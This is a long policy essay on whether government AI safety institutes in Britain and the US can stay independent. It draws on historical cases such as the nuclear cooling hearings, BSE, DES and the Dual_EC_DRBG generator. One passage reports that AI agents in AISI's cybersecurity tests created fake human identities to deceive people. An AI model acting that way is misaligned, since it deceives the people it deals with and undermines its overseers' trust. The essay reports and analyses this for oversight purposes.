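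In late 1970 engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission's test station in Idaho drained a small, electrically heated model of a reactor and turned on the emergency cooling. Steam pressure kept the water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through a break in the pipe. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail, but the result cast doubt on the calculations that predicted they would work. The Commission issued interim rules in June 1971, and the protests that followed led it to open public hearings in January 1972.

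The laboratories' doubts came out at the hearings mainly because outsiders asked about them. Daniel Ford represented the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics from Massachusetts. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, he said at the hearings he had been surprised by how many people at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Idaho station disagreed with the official position. Under questioning, engineers from Oak Ridge said they did not trust the calculations either.

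They had reasons to keep quiet. The Commission division that funded their safety research was also in charge of developing a new type of reactor, and it had been moving money from safety research to that project. Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, pressed the Commission about safety and lost his post in 1973. He later recalled that a senior congressman had told him to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety.

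The hearings led the Commission to tighten its requirements in December 1973, including lowering the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. It had already taken safety research away from the development division. Congress then abolished the Commission. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and two successors opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over energy research and development. The cooling dispute was one cause of the split, but Congress also wanted to bring scattered energy research together during an oil crisis.

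The engineers turned out to be too pessimistic. In December 1978 the Idaho station finally tested emergency cooling on a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. But the engineers had been right in 1972 that the evidence was weak. In many warnings about AI, testers will likewise report that nobody has shown a safeguard to work. Such a warning is easier to suppress than a measured failure, because a minister can say there is no proof of danger.

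### Mad cow disease

In November 1986 pathologists at a laboratory of Britain's agriculture ministry identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). The ministry's job was to support farmers and the food industry, and it shared responsibility for food safety with the health department. For the first half of 1987 its officials restricted what staff could tell outsiders about the disease, partly because they feared the news would hurt exports. Vets around the country therefore took longer to learn what to look for.

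In 1988 the government asked the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood to lead a working party on the disease. According to Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*, the request was secret, and he was caught in a turf war between the two departments. He said the agriculture ministry's people had a "marked tendency to be optimistic". His working party reported in 1989 that the risk to humans seemed remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers kept quoting the finding that the risk seemed remote for years.

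The ministry also controlled the data. The Independent reported that the epidemiologist Roy Anderson made repeated formal requests between 1989 and 1991 for the ministry's main BSE database for an independent study. In 1996 he and his colleagues finally published an analysis of the ministry's records, estimating that people had eaten meat from more than 700,000 infected animals.

Scientists became more worried during the 1990s about the risk of BSE to people. The public never heard of this change, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*. In December 1995 John Pattison, chair of the government's expert committee, accepted an invitation to write to a newspaper and expressed "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe. On 20 March 1996, ministers told Parliament that ten young people had probably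 caught a fatal brain disease from BSE. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

The BSE Inquiry (2000), under the judge Lord Phillips, examined the government's handling of BSE. It criticised nearly 30 senior officials and eight former ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, but generally praised the scientists. Phillips concluded that the ministry did not have a policy of sacrificing consumers to farmers, although many people had assumed it did. Officials and ministers had believed that beef was safe, and were so anxious to prevent a panic that they did not explain how uncertain they were.

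The microbiologist Stephen Dealler did not accept such a mild verdict, saying in *Government urged 'to listen' to experts* that "a lot of publications were prevented". When an MP asked whether senior civil servants had pressured scientists to suppress data, the agriculture minister replied that Phillips had not found this (Hansard (2001)). If the minister was right, the case is more troubling for AI institutes than AD-X2, because a ministry that wanted to reassure people and had sole control of the data could mislead them without anyone lying or giving an improper order.

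The government began changing the system before Phillips reported. In April 2000 it opened the Food Standards Agency, which had no duty to help farmers, and it abolished the agriculture ministry the following year. Phillips added that governments should publish their experts' advice and admit uncertainty, and that expert committees should not make policy. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003) agreed that Pattison's committee should never have seemed to be supporting the beef market.

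### Five safeguards

Separating promotion from safety removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but staff can keep their old attitudes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited the staff who had regulated reactors for the Atomic Energy Commission, and after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook remained. In Japan, the nuclear safety agency was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when three reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulators had served the power companies' interests. Separation would have helped less with BSE if Phillips was right that officials were mainly afraid of panic, since an agency responsible only for safety can fear panic too.

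*A fixed term for the director* is weak protection unless the law also limits dismissal. Astin had neither, so the president could dismiss him at will. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer partway through hers in August 2025, hours after the bureau published poor employment figures. He accused her of rigging them, without giving evidence. Britain gives more protection to the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official economic forecasts. The chancellor can dismiss the chair only if a committee of MPs consents. No chancellor has tried. The rule may have deterred them, or they may never have had a strong reason to try.

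An agency that has the right to publish its findings also needs the right to start the work itself. The Food Standards Agency may publish its advice to ministers, and the Office for Budget Responsibility publishes its forecasts. But in September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without asking the office for a forecast, and the office had no power to publish one on its own initiative. Government bond prices fell sharply, partly because investors did not know how the plans would affect public borrowing. A 2024 law now lets the office assess major tax and spending plans even if the government has not asked. An AI institute that could publish its results but not choose which models to test would have the same weakness the office had in 2022.

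*Outside review* has the best record of the five. It settled the scientific question about AD-X2, although too late to affect the Post Office, and hostile questioning in 1972 revealed what the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff thought. It can also catch honest mistakes. By 2001 scientists in Edinburgh had spent years testing what they thought were sheep's brains for BSE, and their early results were alarming enough that ministers had drawn up plans to slaughter the national flock. The government then asked LGC, the privatised Government Chemist's laboratory, to check samples, and LGC found that they came from cattle.

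Reviewers have more power when a minister needs them. Weeks kept Astin because he could not get a credible review of the Bureau without Bronk's help. A minister who sees no need for a review can easily ignore a committee of distinguished scientists.

*A duty to pass reports on unaltered* covers the yearly letters from the weapons laboratories' directors. No director is publicly known to have asked for an explosive test yet, so it is hard to say whether the duty works there. A similar rule was tested in 2019. American law required the director of national intelligence to send certain urgent complaints from staff to Congress within seven days, but the acting director held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Congress got it about two weeks after the intelligence agencies' inspector general told its committees that it existed. The duty worked because someone other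 than the official blocking the complaint could tell Congress about it. But the inspector general had no protection afterwards, and Trump dismissed him the next year.

### The American institute goes quiet

CAISSI lacks most of these safeguards. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

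The institute's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that political staff will alter or bury findings to please the industry. The evidence for this arrangement comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. Nobody has shown that the institute suppressed a finding. Its budget is about an eighth of AISI's and it has lost staff, so it may have had less to publish.

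Still, the work CAISI continues to publish fits an uncomfortable pattern. NIST's November draft on measuring uplift explains how to run a study but doesn't assess whether any company's model is dangerous. The Bureau of Standards ended up in much the same position after AD-X2, but an outside committee had first publicly confirmed its findings, and CAISI has had no such committee.

An informal reporting line is also harder to check than a formal one. If the law required the institute to report to a White House office, Congress could ask that office what it had received and what it had changed. Under an informal arrangement, each side can say that the other was responsible.

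### The British institute's letter

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The prime minister's office published the letter the next day (official record of de Zoete and Burnikell's letter).

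Southwood had also told ministers that the risk from BSE was uncertain and might be very serious, but the public mostly heard the reassuring part. In 2026, by contrast, the sentence that Burnham read out to a committee of MPs included the uncertainty.

AISI's position in government gave no reason to expect this. Its old ministry had spent three years promoting the AI industry, and the Cabinet Office, where it now sits, also runs AI strategy. Safety work and industry promotion also overlap in the role of the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The address on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that he belongs to both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department.

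But the letter was not a clear case of an unwelcome finding, because it supported what Burnham was about to propose. He himself asked AISI to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He released it on the day he announced a new cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement on keeping humans in control. A prime minister who wanted to calm investors that week could have withheld the letter, and no law would have required anyone to disclose its existence.

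A better sign is that AISI has published bad news about itself. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), AI agents created fake human identities and used them to deceive people during AISI's own cybersecurity tests, and AISI published a report on the incident. The report would not have helped any minister, but it was a weaker test than a report contradicting government policy would be, and the people the agents had contacted might have made the incident public anyway.

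### What closeness to power buys

Some people think CAISSI should welcome the White House's attention, which could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI is their best example. According to AISI, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI in June. After receiving AISI's letter, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, and he offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Budget had just provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of this will go to AISI, but an institute that nobody in power listened to would have had little chance of getting any.

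The history of AD-X2 also shows that distance from ministers does not protect a laboratory. Before he was dismissed, Astin tried to see Weeks and failed, so Weeks heard about the Bureau mainly from its opponents. Afterwards Weeks moved the Bureau to an assistant secretary who had opposed the dismissal, and Weeks eventually became one of the Bureau's strongest supporters. Closeness helped once Weeks knew the Bureau's side and had learned the consequences of attacking it.

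Closeness to the prime minister can also let influence run the other way. A scientist who advises the prime minister every week will learn which conclusions are convenient. If a policy had been failing in June, AISI's chief technology officer would have had to report this to the prime minister as an institute leader, though she might have helped design the policy as an adviser. Separating the two jobs would lose some influence, but it would give AISI a senior person with no policy to defend.

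Another option is to keep the access and change the institute's legal status. *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, September 2024) summarised a proposal to make AISI an independent body at arm's length from ministers, but not a regulator. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta had contributed to the proposal. An institute that could publish freely but could not stop a release would suit developers quite well, though that alone is not a reason to reject the idea.

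Arm's-length status does not protect a body from the influence of companies, and an AI institute also depends on companies for access. Matt Clifford, who chairs the research agency ARIA, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep both posts. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest".

### A register of findings

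The most informative test would be a finding that ministers plainly did not want. Suppose AISI found a serious flaw in a model a few days after its developer had promised a large investment in Britain. If the institute published the finding on time and its directors kept their jobs, that would show much more than the November letter did. In the United States, CAISI could start by resuming its reports on particular models, including those of American companies close to the White House.

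One case could be a lucky exception, and a successful suppression would leave no trace. Parliament or Congress could address both problems by requiring an institute to keep a public register of its tests. Staff would enter each test when they began it, and later add the date they finished, whether the result was reassuring or worrying, and the date of publication. They could keep the details secret, even the name of the model.

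Suppose that after two years the register lists 40 finished reports, 20 reassuring and 20 worrying, and that the institute has published 18 of the reassuring ones but only 10 of the worrying ones. If a report's findings had no effect on whether it was published, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur only about 1.4% of the time. Chance would be a poor explanation, but the gap could still have an innocent cause, because worrying reports are more likely to contain details that would help an attacker. Someone outside the institute with the right clearance would have to read the 10 unpublished worrying reports to determine whether they were kept secret for that reason.

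## Whether closeness to the security services helps or harms the research

The security services often know best which of an AI institute's findings would help an attacker, and they have knowledge that the institute's testers need. But a science agency that relies on secret evidence cannot show outsiders why they should believe its findings.

Britain and the United States have both brought their security services into AI testing. Britain's AISI works with the defence ministry's laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has a key role in a model-testing programme that the White House finalised in August 2026.

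### What the state knows that others don't

DSIT claims that only governments can run the most sensitive tests. This is clearly true for nuclear weapons, because their designs are secret by law. The specialists who helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier could recognise a dangerous answer because they already knew the correct one.

The argument for closeness is more limited for biological weapons, because most of the science is in journals and most of the experts work at universities. But defence laboratories know more about the practical steps where people trying to turn a germ into a weapon usually fail. A tester without this knowledge might worry about a model that explains an easy step well and overlook one that solves a hard step. A list of the hard steps would also help an attacker, so testers have to keep both their questions and the answers secret.

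Hacking research depends less on state secrets, because companies and academics find software flaws all the time. AISI used tasks that required no such secrets to measure how quickly models were improving at hacking. An intelligence agency can add information about what hostile states are trying to do and which flaws nobody has fixed yet.

Developers may also tell a trusted state body things that they would not publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Yet METR, which is not a state body, has employee-like access at Anthropic, so developers may care more about the terms of access than about who employs the tester.

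### The Data Encryption Standard

NIST has worked with the NSA on encryption for about fifty years. The relationship is awkward because the NSA wants Americans to have strong encryption and its foreign targets to have weak encryption, and both buy the same products.

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked the public for a way to encrypt sensitive but unclassified government data. Few people replied, so it asked again in August 1974. IBM submitted a method that grew out of its work on cash machines. The Bureau had little expertise of its own and asked the NSA to help judge the entries. IBM's method became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

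DES scrambles a message eight characters at a time, in 16 rounds, using a secret key. Much of its strength comes from eight tables that replace one short string of binary digits with another. The Bureau published the whole method, including the tables, but not the reasons for choosing the numbers in them. IBM explained that the NSA had asked it to keep sensitive test findings secret. Some outsiders suspected that the tables hid a "trapdoor" that would let the NSA read messages.

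After an investigation by Senate staff, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the tables but had not tampered with the design. Sceptics could check little of this because the full study was classified and only a summary was public.

In the early 1990s they learned the reason for the secrecy, after two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and compares the results within each pair. The unknown key affects both messages equally as they enter each table, so it cancels out when they are compared. If the tables turn certain differences into others more often than they should, the attacker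 can gradually work out the key.

DES resisted differential cryptanalysis surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir needed the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of their choosing, which made the attack impractical. Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, later explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about the method by 1974 and had designed the tables to defeat it. After talks with the NSA, the team decided not to give its reasons, because they would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the IBM team had to keep the secret for 18 years.

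It is unclear how much credit the NSA deserves. The Senate committee found that IBM had made all the important decisions, but according to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the tables. Either way, the agency understood the attack and allowed a standard that resisted it to be released worldwide.

The key had 56 binary digits, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. According to the NSA's history, the agency had wanted 48 digits and IBM had wanted 64. Each extra digit doubles the time it takes to try every key. Most people at a workshop the Bureau held in 1976 thought a machine to try them all would cost $10 million to $12 million and take between six months and ten years to finish. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could finish in a day.

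In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At the same speed, a comparable search would have taken about 20 months for a 64-bit key, which has 256 times as many possible values, and about 13 minutes for a 48-bit key.

The NSA's defenders can point out that most scientists the Senate staff consulted expected DES to be secure for at least five to ten years, and it was. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), a former NSA evaluator said the agency wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible but had not expected people to use it for so long. NIST withdrew DES in 2005.

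Outsiders were therefore right to worry about the key but wrong about the tables. Anyone could count the digits in the key and debate the cost of searching for it, but only people with secret knowledge could judge the tables. Publishing the algorithm also helped outsiders catch up. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of the project, quotes the view that DES did more than anything else to spur the study of code-breaking, because it finally gave researchers a serious algorithm to attack.

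### A generator that might have had a master key

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. An attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the keys without breaking the encryption itself. In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The generator has a secret internal number. At each step, it uses one fixed constant to update this number and another to produce output. Anyone who chose the two constants together could have kept a third number that connected them. With that third number and about 32 characters' worth of output, they could calculate the internal number and predict all the generator's later output. Nobody could tell from the generator itself whether anyone had kept the third number.

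Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated the problem in a short conference talk in August 2007, about a year after NIST published the standard. They had no way to find out whether the NSA had kept the number, and they did not accuse it of doing so. NIST left the generator in the standard. The generator was slow, so few programmers had a reason to pick it, but the security company RSA made it the default in a widely used set of tools. Reuters reported in 2013 that RSA had done so under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product.

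In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described efforts to weaken commercial encryption and pointed to this standard. Within days NIST told people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 it removed the generator from its recommendations. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA had the master key, but a standards agency needs to be able to rule that out, and NIST could not.

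People other than the agency that designed the generator can also exploit a possible weakness of this kind. Juniper Networks, a network equipment maker, used the generator in its firewalls with its own constant. In 2012 an intruder replaced that constant, and Juniper did not disclose the unauthorised code until December 2015. Until then, anyone who knew the number behind the new constant could probably decrypt customers' traffic.

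NIST asked its main advisory committee to review what had gone wrong, and the committee brought in outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest. In July 2014 the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and rely less on the NSA. NIST could still consult the agency, as the law required on some matters, but it had to be able to judge the agency's advice and reject it when necessary, which in Britain would have been called being an "intelligent customer".

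The NSA's knowledge was more useful to NIST in 1974 than in 2006. In 1974, the NSA was part of a small group about 16 years ahead of the published research. By 2006, two outsiders needed about a year to find the danger in an algorithm the NSA had supplied. An AI institute deciding whether to defer to a security agency could start by asking how far ahead the agency is in the relevant subject.

### Open competitions

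By the time of the second dispute, NIST had already found a better way to choose an encryption standard. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a successor to DES and required them to publish and explain their designs. In 1998 it accepted 15 candidates and asked everyone, including the rival teams, to attack them. It held public conferences on the results and reduced the field to five in 1999. The NSA examined the finalists too, but now as one reviewer among many. In October 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard the following year, with keys of at least 128 bits.

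NIST used the same approach for post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. It asked for proposals in December 2016, accepted 69 as complete, and published the first three standards in August 2024. Outsiders found serious faults in some of the candidates during the review. In early 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed how to break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two academics in Belgium broke SIKE, another surviving candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both schemes had already passed several rounds of review, so a small closed committee could easily have approved one of them.

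An open contest does not remove suspicion. In 2013 NIST proposed changing some settings of Keccak, the winner of another of its competitions, to make it faster. Keccak's designers supported the change, but the Snowden reports had just appeared and critics feared another deliberate weakening, so NIST went back to the original settings. NIST probably gave up a reasonable improvement because people no longer trusted its motives. In 2022 Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer with entries in the post-quantum contest, sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA.

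The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which depend on different mathematics. Three days before the announcement, eight large companies had endorsed a faster move to those standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). This is good news for NIST but only modest evidence for open competitions, because the statement does not name the weak algorithms and years of public study had missed the weaknesses.

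AI institutes could hold similar contests for methods that outlast any one model, such as ways to detect deception or to stop an agent from exceeding its permissions. Each team would publish its method and try to break the other teams' methods. A contest would be far too slow for testing a particular model, since the post-quantum contest took almost eight years to produce a standard. It also couldn't include the parts of a biological test that must stay secret.

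### Access by agreement

Developers give AISI their models before release voluntarily, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. In 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require the institute to tell the public about its testing and did not cover every leading developer.

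In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also made agreements, and the government updated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A group from several agencies was to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the government had not disclosed the terms.

President Trump then gave the security agencies a larger role. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out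 compulsory licensing. NIST, whose institute has since stopped publishing reports on particular models, has only a consultative role.

Officials finished the details of the voluntary AI safety tests by 3 August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, could not find out what officials would measure or how they would report the results. Officials went over the framework with companies at the White House the next day, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participants would see it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

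There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but it is harder to see why the rules for taking part should be secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were also unhappy.

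The tests are also less voluntary than they look, because in June the government had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took both models off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security. A developer that declines the tests has to consider whether the same might happen to its next model. This pressure may get the government more access than goodwill would. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes how much the agency hopes to see. But the reviews cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). AISI and university researchers can test open-weight models without permission.

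### The 17-day interruption

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and a British official confirmed the report the next day. An American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and to secure US systems before partners received the models.

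Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that only certain American organisations could use it for now. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Reuters' account, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), gives no reason for the change.

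The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic was already holding back models before the first report, so AISI probably went without some access for longer.

The American concern had some merit, since it makes sense to repair important networks before more people can use a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. But AISI is part of a close ally's government and works with that ally's intelligence services, and neither tie protected its access. American security officials could interrupt British testing with a request that had no legal force. An institute with fewer ties to either country's security services might have had even less success getting the models back, or the White House might not have thought of it as a foreign government body in the first place.

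Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. Developers would then have a legal reason to cooperate, but if the White House told them not to, they could still release the model elsewhere first and in Britain later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could act as an honest broker on technical questions because it does not belong to either AI superpower. Other countries may be less willing to trust it in that role if Washington decides when it sees a model.

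### From "safety" to "security"

When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in February 2025, the government argued that the new name described the risks that mattered most: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Ministers also presented the change as part of their economic growth plan, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services the same day.

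Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, welcomed the possibility that the safety institute would investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, since hackers can attack such models and extract sensitive data from them. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear these systems for use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation of the kind that engineers use for safety-critical systems, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

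Others feared that the institute would neglect dangers that do not involve an enemy. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar shift in American policy, from giving AI systems human values (safety) to protecting them from outside threats (security). This definition of security does not easily cover a model that deceives its own developer.

AISI's work has mostly not narrowed. The institute has funded alignment research since it changed its name, and its directors' letter in November 2026 was about keeping AI under human control. Bias did drop out of its remit, as ministers had said it would. Khlaaf's concern about defence is much harder to assess, because tests of a military system would probably be secret, so the public would not learn whether they were superficial. The narrowing is clearer in the United States, because the classified tests in the June order concern only hacking.

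### What an institute could publish

Much of an institute's work would be of little use to an attacker. With DES, the Bureau published the algorithm and kept secret only the reasoning behind part of it. An AI institute could similarly publish its harmless findings and withhold only those that would help an attacker.

| Finding | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The date and length of a test, the testers' level of access, and whether the model's safeguards were on | Publish when the model comes out |
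| General methods, error margins and results on harmless substitute tasks | Publish when the model comes out |
| Whether a model crossed a danger threshold in a secret test | Publish the verdict and its uncertainty, but not the questions |
| A way around a model's safeguards, or a flaw in widely used software | Tell the developer first, and publish after a repair or a fixed delay |
| The step in making a weapon that a model helped with | Keep secret, but let a cleared outsider read it |

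It would be hardest to agree on when to publish verdicts about a model's dangers. Telling the public that a model can help with a biological weapon might attract people who want one. But if the model is already on sale, customers and other governments need to know. And if an institute publishes only reassuring verdicts, people will infer the worrying ones from its silence.

Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement of 5 December is an example of partial disclosure. The companies told organisations that a weakness existed and which standards to move to, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. A hospital, for example, can act on this information. It also helps a rival code-breaker, who learns that a weakness exists but would still have to find it.

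Institutes should also set shorter delays than the NSA did. IBM's secret lasted from 1974 until academics rediscovered the attack around 1990. AI models elsewhere may now reproduce a discovery within months, and the two companies warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. Once others have made the discovery, secrecy mainly keeps it from defenders.

### Evidence that would settle the argument

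Governments could measure how much secret knowledge improves their tests by giving the same models to two teams, one with access to classified information and one without, and comparing their verdicts. If the teams agreed on all of the first 20 models, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%. To bring that upper limit down to 5%, they would have to agree on about 60 models in a row, which could take several years. A few disagreements would be informative much sooner. If the cleared team kept finding real dangers that the other had missed, that would be a strong argument for working with the security services on that subject. The results might well favour secrecy for nuclear weapons and openness for hacking.

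The claim that developers share more with a trusted state body is easier to check. AISI, the American agencies and METR could publish how long they had to test each model, whether they could switch off its safeguards, and what the developer refused to show them. Nobody can compare these arrangements properly because the American framework is secret.

Outsiders may also be unable to correct a security agency's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA's director both setting the threshold for a covered model and deciding which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests independently, since they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Agencies would still make the final decision.

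These centres would be independent of AI developers, but several depend on defence money and some already work for the NSA. Congress could require them to publish how often they disagreed with the agency and how often it changed its decision, which they could do without revealing anything about a weapon or a model.

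## Whether government can hire, equip and keep a research staff

An AI institute with legal independence and access to state secrets can still fail because it can't recruit good enough researchers. This is the sceptics' most practical objection, since even people who want the state to do the research have to answer it. AI companies compete for the same small group of researchers and can pay them far more. In *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, the Civil Service Commission, which regulates British civil service recruitment, gives AI as an example of a field in which the service "simply struggles to recruit".

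Some work is much harder for a government to staff than the rest. A government can usually keep its nuclear weapons designers because they can't easily do the same work for a private employer. Writing standards and running an incident register take skills that many public bodies already have. The hardest work to staff needs people who can train large models and analyse how they work internally, and often needs them for years. This includes alignment research and serious attempts to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

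### Two inventions at Teddington

Britain's National Physical Laboratory hired Alan Turing in October 1945. Within months he had designed the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a general-purpose electronic computer that would keep its program in memory. The laboratory approved the design in March 1946 but had no electronics team to build it, so it turned to the Post Office. The Post Office's engineers had built code-breaking machines during the war, but they were now busy repairing the telephone system.

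In 1947 some of Turing's colleagues began building a small test machine themselves, but the director stopped them and gave the job to a new electronics group, which was slow to start. Turing took leave in Cambridge that autumn. In May 1948 he resigned to join Manchester University, where engineers ran a program on their own small computer that June.

After Turing left, his colleagues finished a smaller version, the Pilot ACE, in May 1950. It was one of the fastest computers in the world, and English Electric later sold about 30 machines based on it. The full-sized ACE did not run until 1958, when it was already out of date.

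In 1965 Donald Davies, who had worked on the Pilot ACE, had the laboratory's other major idea in computing, which was a way for many computer users to share the same lines. A telephone call holds a line open throughout, but someone at a computer terminal sends a short burst of data and then stops to think, so a line reserved for one user would be idle most of the time. Davies proposed cutting messages into short blocks, or "packets", each labelled with its destination. Small computers at the junctions would forward each packet as soon as a line was free. Paul Baran of RAND had worked out a similar scheme a few years earlier, but Davies did not know about it.

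Davies's group had a network working on the laboratory's own site by about 1970. Davies wanted a national one too, but the Post Office had a monopoly on the lines between sites and did not take up the plan. In October 1967 Roger Scantlebury, a member of the group, presented its design at a conference in Tennessee. Lawrence Roberts was there to describe a network planned by ARPA, as DARPA was then called, and he adopted some of the British ideas. ARPA paid a contractor to build the junction computers and made its first connection in October 1969. By 1971 its network, the forerunner of the internet, linked 15 sites.

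David Yates tells both stories in *Turing's Legacy* (1997), a history of computing at the laboratory. They are good evidence that a few people on public salaries can invent something important. Both projects ran into trouble when the laboratory needed someone else to build them. Turing left because of the delays, not the pay, and Davies's plan needed the consent of another public body with different priorities.

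The stories do not show that governments are bad at building things at scale, since ARPA was also part of a government. It had money for construction and funded many of the university computing groups it wanted to connect. AISI has done well with Inspect, its testing software, which other people can simply download. A secure computing centre would be more like the ACE, because it would have to be built.

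### Pay, budgets and buildings

The geneticist Paul Nurse reviewed British research organisations for the government in 2023. He found that public laboratories struggled to recruit and keep specialists because of limits on pay, and that short-term funding made it hard for them to plan. Responsibility for them was also scattered across departments, and no one oversaw them all. Nurse ran a large research institute himself, which may have inclined him to favour more funding, but his complaints about pay match what the civil service regulator says about AI.

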